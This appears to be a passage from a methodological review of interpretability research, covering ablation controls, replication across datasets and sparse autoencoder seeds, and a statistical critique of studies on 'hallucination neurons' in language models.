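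The method can also use adaptive sampling, in which the researcher concentrates on interventions likely to expose failures, then weights the results to recover the original average. If a type of intervention comes up twice as often as in the original distribution, each instance counts half as much. Drawing a fixed share of interventions from the original distribution limits the weights. In one experiment on a small image classifier, adaptive sampling raised the number of runs needed from 64 to 131. It is better suited to finding failures than to confirming that they are rare.

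The choice of interventions can greatly affect the result. In the same image experiments, Asiaee removed half of a layer's 512 units and compared the reduced network with the original while swapping activations between images. The two networks agreed 99% of the time when each remaining unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%.

Setting negative recoveries to 0 also biases tests of whether a single feature has any effect. Suppose that patching a feature gives a recovery of 0.1 on half the prompts and −0.1 on the other half. The true average is 0, but setting the negative values to 0 raises it to 0.05, which will be significantly above 0 with enough runs. Limiting recoveries to the range from −1 to 1 instead keeps the negative values and avoids this bias.

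### Comparing with random and matched features

The simplest control is to ablate randomly chosen features in the same way. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, looked for neurons behind made-up academic references in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. For each part of a reference, they selected between 30 and 224 neurons, out of about 1.77 million, whose activity predicted errors. They set those neurons to zero and measured how often the model got that part right, then repeated this with five random sets of neurons.

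| Part of the reference | No ablation | Selected neurons ablated | Random neurons ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% |
| DOI (permanent identifier) | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% |

The paper reports a mean improvement of 8.6 percentage points from ablating the selected neurons rather than random ones. Most of that difference arises because random ablation lowered accuracy by 7.6 points on average. Ablating the selected neurons raised accuracy by only about 1 point over the intact model, with gains for three parts and losses for two. The comparison with random neurons is the right test of whether the selected neurons are unusual, but a claim that ablating them reduces errors should rest on the comparison with the intact model.

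The experiment was also small, with about 100 references per condition (ten topics, two citation styles and five references per prompt). Even if these were independent, the difference between two title accuracies would have a standard error of about 5.7 points, so the gain of 6.5 points could easily be chance. The paper's test of selected against random neurons treats the parts of a reference as the data points and drops one near-tie, which leaves four. The smallest possible p-value is then 0.0625, so the test could not have reached 0.05. It would be better to treat topics as the data points and use more of them.

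Comparing against a few random sets isn't enough, because their effects vary widely. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) ablated 500 random sets of 140 channels in an image model, and the middle 95% of results ranged from a 28% reduction in the measured signal to a 21% increase. As in a permutation test, the number of random sets also limits how small the p-value can be. With five sets, it can't fall below 1/6.

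*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) used 320 random sets of neurons to test the neurons linked with each of 16 constructs. For eight constructs, ablating the linked neurons at the end of training raised the loss more than ablating any random set did. All eight results passed Holm's correction, but only narrowly, as no result could have passed with 318 random sets. Testing 89 latents the same way would take at least 1,779 random sets.

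The controls should also resemble the feature in ways that affect how much damage an ablation does. A random latent may almost never fire, so ablating it has little effect and any active latent looks important by comparison. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) therefore chose control latents from the same layer with similar firing rates and strengths. It tested 405 latents from Pythia models that each fired unusually often before a particular token. A latent passed if ablating it raised the loss on that token significantly more than on other tokens. About 45% of the latents passed, compared with 0.5% of the controls tested on the same tokens.

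The paper also checked whether its test could detect effects that should exist, by ablating directions chosen with gradients to influence the token in question. The test detected 90% of these directions in the two Pythia-160M settings, but in the two Pythia-410M settings ablating them often had the wrong relative effect. When a latent fails the test in Pythia-410M, the result is therefore hard to interpret.

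*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) combines these requirements into a sensible rule. It calls a latent causal only if the effect of ablating it is large enough, larger than the effect of ablating matched controls, and specific to the concept. The researchers fixed the criteria for each part in advance.

### When other components take over

If either of two latents is enough to make a model refuse, a screen that ablates latents one at a time will miss both. Some components become more active when others stop working. In GPT-2, Wang and colleagues found backup heads that take over part of the IOI task after the main heads are ablated.

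Pandey reports a possible large-scale example in attention heads linked both to false statements and to agreeing with a user's mistakes. Replacing the heads' outputs with their averages showed that the heads were necessary in Mistral-7B but not in models with 70 billion parameters. In the larger models, patching the heads from a clean run still restored the behaviour, while patching random heads had almost no effect. Pandey attributes this to larger models spreading the same function over more components.

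Another of Pandey's results fits that explanation. Removing the relevant direction from the whole residual stream, which also removes what any backup writes along it, raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of agreeing with mistakes by 27 points. But a failed ablation isn't itself evidence of redundancy, because ablating an unimportant component gives the same result. Researchers can test for redundancy by ablating a component together with its suspected backups. If the components are redundant, the combined ablation should have a much larger effect than the separate ablations added together.

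Testing every pair of 89 latents would take 3,916 tests, so it is better to choose groups in advance, such as latents that fire on the same texts. Recording how other components respond to an ablation can reveal backups that weren't active before. The researcher can then repeat the ablation while holding those components at their normal values.

A poor dictionary can also make an important feature look unimportant. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) trained SAEs on a toy model with known features and matched latents to them by direction. In a degraded SAE, up to 77% of the matched latents had no causal effect, compared with 9% in an excellent one.

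### Activations outside their normal range

An intervention can also make an unimportant feature look important by pushing the network into a state that never occurs naturally. Chen and colleagues call amplification their clearest evidence that the selected neurons cause errors. When they multiplied the activations of the title neurons by four, the share of correct titles fell from 76.3% to 4.7%. But none of the author fields and only 2.4% of the DOIs were correct either. This looks more like general damage than a specific effect on titles, and the paper's random control covered ablation but not amplification. When they doubled the activations instead, title accuracy fell by 3.1 points, which is well within the noise for about 100 references.

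Guo and colleagues measured how the effect of steering a latent changes with steering strength. They also estimated the effect from gradients, which describe how the output responds to very small changes. When they steered by up to the latent's highest observed activation, this estimate almost always predicted the direction of the effect. At five times that strength, the actual effect per unit differed from the estimate by more than half for most latents. Steering at that strength is therefore weak evidence of what a latent does at its normal values.

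Researchers should test several strengths within the observed range and apply the same changes to control features. They can also replace the feature's activation with its value on a different prompt, which guarantees a value that occurs naturally. That value can still be unnatural in combination with the network's other activations, so checking performance on unrelated text is also useful.

### Necessity and sufficiency

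Ablating and activating the same feature can lead to opposite conclusions about its importance. If a model refuses only when two latents are both active, ablating either one stops the refusal, but activating one alone does nothing. If either latent is enough to cause a refusal, activating one causes it, but ablating one doesn't stop it while the other is active. A researcher who runs only one kind of experiment will miss the latents' importance in one of these cases.

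*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* used both kinds of test, ablating latents where they were active and activating them where they were normally silent. Of the latents, 45% passed the ablation test, 65% passed the activation test, and 70% passed at least one. About 40% therefore passed both, 25% passed only the activation test, and 5% passed only the ablation test.

Passing such a test doesn't establish necessity or sufficiency in the strict sense. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) tested latents tied to a single token and describes its results as evidence of necessity. Ablating these latents lowered the model's score for the token more than ablating controls of similar strength did, and the difference was significant in all eight combinations of model and SAE. That shows a specific effect, but a lower score doesn't mean the model stops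 producing the token. To claim necessity, the researcher also has to report how much of the behaviour the ablation removes.

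## Repeating the analysis on new data, tasks and dictionaries

A corrected p-value accounts for chance variation between samples of prompts from the same source, but not for the choice of source, the task, or the training run that produced the dictionary. A latent might separate refused from answered prompts only in one researcher's templates, and the next SAE trained on the same model might not contain it at all. Researchers can check whether a result depends on the source, task or training run by repeating the analysis and changing one at a time.

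### Prompts from another source

The simplest way to repeat the analysis is to test only the features shortlisted in the first study, on prompts from another author or dataset. The family of tests is then just the shortlist, so with 20 features the Bonferroni cutoff is 0.0025 instead of the $2.0\times10^{-6}$ needed for a whole GPT-2 dictionary.

Because of the winner's curse, the new sample has to be large enough to detect an effect smaller than the published one. In the earlier example, the true d was 0.3, but the significant results gave an average estimate of 0.52. A researcher who trusts the 0.52 would plan for about 58 prompts per group to get 80% power in a single test at the 5% level, but the real power would be about 37%. The report of the repeated analysis should therefore give the new estimate and its confidence interval next to the old one, whether or not the new result is significant.

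A single new source also shows little about how much the effect varies between sources. With five sources, a two-sided sign test gives p = 0.0625 even if the effect has the same direction in all of them. Listing the estimate for each source is more useful.

### The claim about hallucination neurons

Research on "hallucination neurons" shows that parts of a finding can replicate separately. A language model hallucinates when it gives a plausible but false answer. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) claimed in *H-Neurons* that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons can be used to predict when this happens, that these neurons make models too compliant, and that they arise before a model learns to follow instructions.

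To select the neurons, they asked each model questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA ten times each. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. For every neuron, they divided the length of the vector it adds to its layer's output by the length of the whole output. They averaged this score separately over the answer tokens and over the other tokens. They then trained a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, as in the lasso, to recognise the answer tokens of false answers from these scores. They took the neurons with positive coefficients as the hallucination neurons.

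In Gemma-3-4B, this selected about 35 of 348,160 neurons. These neurons identified false answers to trivia questions with 76.9% accuracy, compared with 62.0% for the same number of randomly chosen neurons. On biomedical questions, the figures were 71.0% and 56.0%. Across six models and four datasets, the selected neurons did worse than random ones in only one of 24 comparisons.

These results show that the selected neurons help to predict errors on other data, but not that the method would select the same neurons from other data, which matters for any claim that these particular neurons are special.

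### Why an L1 penalty selects almost arbitrarily

If two neurons always have identical scores, the classifier's predictions depend only on the sum of their coefficients, so coefficients of 2 and 0 predict exactly as well as 1 and 1. The L1 penalty, which is the sum of the absolute values, is 2 for both pairs, so the choice between them depends on the details of the software. An L2 penalty, which is the sum of the squares, is 4 for the first pair and 2 for the second, so it divides the weight equally between the neurons.

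Real neurons are rarely identical, but a small difference between two similar neurons can determine which one an L1-penalized regression selects. Suppose two neurons have a correlation of 0.95 with each other, and of 0.40 and 0.385 with the outcome. If the L1 penalty in a linear regression is just strong enough to exclude any single neuron whose correlation with the outcome is below 0.2, the first neuron gets all the weight and the second gets none. With 500 responses, the difference between two such correlations has a standard error of about 0.013, so a new sample could easily reverse their order. The second neuron would then replace the first with almost no effect on accuracy.

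Statisticians have known about this since at least 2005, when Zou and Hastie described it and proposed combining the two penalties, which tends to select correlated variables together.

### The same signal from different neurons

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) proposed five checks for claims of this kind and applied them to Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a related model for medicine. The predictive result replicated. In Gemma, classifiers with four to nine neurons reached an AUC of 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on the biomedical dataset BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open, a set of web questions.

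The first three checks concern the choice of neurons within one dataset. They use the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons two sets share divided by the number of distinct neurons across both. The table shows the results for Gemma, using a second TriviaQA run that selected ten neurons.

| Check | Warning sign | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons with a correlation above 0.7 (in absolute value) with an unselected one | more than about 30% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
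| Mean Jaccard index between sets from five resamples of the data | below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Selected neurons that also rank at the top with an L2 penalty | below 50% | 1 of 10 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 4 |

All nine results are warning signs. Two sets of equal size with a Jaccard index of $J$ share a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of their members, so an index of 0.47 corresponds to about 64%. Cavus and colleagues call their thresholds empirical guidelines. The correlation threshold is rather loose, because two neurons with a correlation of 0.7 share only about half their variance, so one may be a poor substitute for the other. A more direct test would remove the selected neurons from the data and refit the classifier. If the AUC stayed near 0.81, the first set would not be unique.

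The fourth check compares suppressing the selected neurons with suppressing random neurons from the same layers. Suppressing Gemma's nine selected neurons lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%, while suppressing random neurons lowered it to 48.2%. In MedGemma, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy on BioASQ from 48.6% to 47.7%, while suppressing random neurons raised it to 50.4%. The paper concludes that the effects exceed those of random neurons, but the significance tests it reports compare the suppressed model only with the intact one.

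The direction is also surprising, because removing neurons that cause false answers should raise accuracy. One possible reason is that Cavus and colleagues kept every neuron with a nonzero coefficient, including any that predict correct answers, whereas Gao and colleagues kept only those with positive coefficients.

### Comparing overlap with chance

The fifth check compares the sets selected from different datasets. Two random sets of $a$ and $b$ features from a pool of $d$ share $ab/d$ members on average. Two random sets of 100 latents from a dictionary of 24,576 therefore share

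$$\frac{100\times100}{24{,}576}\approx0.4$$

members. They share three or more less than 1% of the time, so an overlap of three already looks significant.

The overlap expected by chance depends on the pool from which the latents are drawn, however. Guo and colleagues' filter on firing rates left only 679 GPT-2 latents, and two random sets of 100 from those 679 share about 15. An overlap of 15 would seem far above chance if the calculation used the whole dictionary, even though the filter alone explains it. Larger sets also share more latents by chance. Baker and Li compared sets of 256 latents from a dictionary of 2,048, for which chance gives 32 shared latents and a Jaccard index of 0.067.

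In Gemma, the neuron sets for TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons. The overlap expected by chance is about 0.0002 neurons, and Cavus and colleagues report $p=2.4\times10^{-17}$. TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one neuron, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none.

The tiny p-value rules out random selection from all 348,160 neurons, but nobody would expect the selection to be random. Unless the researcher rescales the scores, an L1 penalty favours neurons whose scores vary a lot, because they need only small coefficients. Two datasets could therefore yield some of the same neurons for reasons unrelated to hallucination. Repeating the whole selection many times on both datasets with shuffled labels would show how much overlap the method produces by itself.

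The classifiers transferred even where the neurons didn't overlap. The NQ-Open classifier reached an AUC of 0.809 on BioASQ, and the BioASQ classifier reached 0.646 on NQ-Open. One would expect this if many correlated neurons carry the same signal and each fit selects a few of them. The BioASQ classifier ranked the NQ-Open answers somewhat correctly, but its cutoff was wrong for the new data. Its balanced accuracy there was 0.500, no better than guessing, so the cutoff would need adjusting before use.

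### Other kinds of task

TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open all consist of factual questions. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested a wider range of domains. They trained classifiers on trivia, law, financial sentiment, school science, moral judgement and security flaws in code, using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They then tested every classifier on every domain.

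The average AUC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains, and the gap was at least 0.16 in each of the five models. The trivia classifiers averaged 0.861 on trivia but between 0.510 and 0.634 on other domains. Transfer between law and science was a partial exception, with average AUCs of 0.698 in one direction and 0.722 in the other. Some classifiers did much worse than guessing, such as one model's code classifier, which had an AUC of 0.210 on moral judgements.

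Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination involves different neurons in different domains. The evidence for poor transfer between domains is good, but the explanation is less certain because the answer format changed along with the domain. The trivia questions ask for free text, the legal ones offer five choices, and the moral ones have two possible answers. Choosing the wrong label out of two is also hardly a hallucination in the original sense. If a model gives one label too often, a classifier can predict errors just by detecting that label. There is no reason to expect such a classifier to work on trivia, and it could easily do worse than guessing on another task with two labels. Asking the same trivia and legal questions both as free text and as multiple choice would separate the effect of the domain from that of the answer format.

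Poor transfer also doesn't show that the neurons differ, because the same neurons may need different coefficients in another domain. To test this, a researcher can keep the trivia neurons, fit new coefficients on legal questions, and compare the result with random neurons treated the same way. The researcher can also measure the overlap between the sets selected in each domain. Within a domain, refitting with five random seeds gave an average Jaccard index of 0.467, which means two sets share about 64% of their neurons. Overlap between domains should be judged against the overlap within a domain as well as against chance.

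Vaddi and Vaddi used too few shuffles to support their report that 57 of 60 within-domain classifiers beat chance after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. With 20 shuffles per classifier, the smallest valid p-value is 1/21, or 0.0476. The cutoff for 57 findings among 60 tests is 0.0475, and the other three p-values are larger, so none of the 60 would pass. Many of the AUCs are far too high to be due to chance, but showing this after correction would require more shuffles. The test sets were also small, with 26 to 264 questions each.

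The interventions gave no significant results. Setting the selected neurons to zero changed the error rate within a domain by 0.19 percentage points (p = 0.32). This doesn't directly contradict Gao and colleagues, because they measured compliance, for example with false premises and harmful requests. Together, the three studies support the claim that small sets of neurons predict false answers to factual questions, but not that one particular set is responsible for hallucination in general.

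### Dictionaries from different training runs

Everyone who studies Gemma 3 4B studies the same 348,160 neurons. SAE latents can differ between studies of the same model, because they depend on a second training run that starts from random weights. The five-seed check in the GPT-2 audit used different prompts but the same SAE, so it did not test this source of variation.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained nine SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximise the average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Two SAEs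 shared 42% of their latents, and about 35% of latents appeared in just one of the nine. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. The overlap was smaller for larger dictionaries and grew with longer training.

An earlier paper, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), reported that its training runs were robust across two seeds. The SAEs from those seeds may still have learned different latents, since SAEs with different latents can perform equally well overall.

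Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent, they measured how often another SAE had a decoder direction whose cosine with the latent's own was at least 0.7. The average was about 75%, higher than the 42% in Pythia, but the model, layer and dictionary size were different, and the matching rule did not use the encoder. A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance, since the best match among 16,384 random directions in GPT-2 would be about 0.14, but it still allows an angle of about 45 degrees.

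The type of SAE made a large difference. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the largest activations on each token, while JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Latents found in at least 95% of other SAEs | Latents found in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
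| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

About 8% of the TopK SAEs' latents were still unstable after training on up to 10 billion tokens. The unstable latents fired less often and tended to respond to word fragments, such as "Tro" at the start of a word. Removing them harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable latents, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones.

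Stability across seeds also distinguishes trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents reappeared across seeds. In tests by Heap and colleagues, description scores often failed to distinguish trained networks from random ones.

### What a claim about latent 17 can mean

Suppose latent 17 passes every test for refusal, but a second SAE has no latent with a similar direction. The ablation result still holds, because it describes how the model's output changes when a researcher subtracts a certain vector on certain tokens. But the mismatch weakens the claim that latent 17 is a natural unit of the model, which any good dictionary should contain.

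The second SAE may represent the same information with different latents. Gerasimov and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. Many different sets of directions can describe the same plane, and each seed led to a different set. In GPT-2, the unstable latents of different SAEs also covered largely the same subspace.

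A researcher can check for this by predicting latent 17's activation from the second SAE's latents on the same texts. If five of them together predict it well, the researcher can ablate those five and compare the effect with that of ablating latent 17. The claim is then about a group of directions instead of one latent. If the prediction fails, the second SAE has probably left the information in its reconstruction error, since the first SAE computed latent 17 from the same activations.

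It also helps to repeat the whole screen on each new dictionary and report the strongest effect in each, since such summaries can be stable even when individual latents aren't. Naihin and Stambler measured how well the best single latent identified various concepts, using three training seeds per method. Average accuracy was 0.667 ± 0.003 for standard SAEs and 0.813 ± 0.013 for their own version, a difference much larger than the variation between seeds.

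Three dictionaries are too few to establish that a particular latent is stable. A latent that appears in only 37% of dictionaries has a 5% chance of appearing in all three. With ten dictionaries, a latent would have to appear at a rate of 74% to have the same chance of appearing in all ten. The dictionaries also have to start from different random weights. According to Paulo and Belrose, every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed, so agreement between those SAEs may partly reflect their shared starting point.
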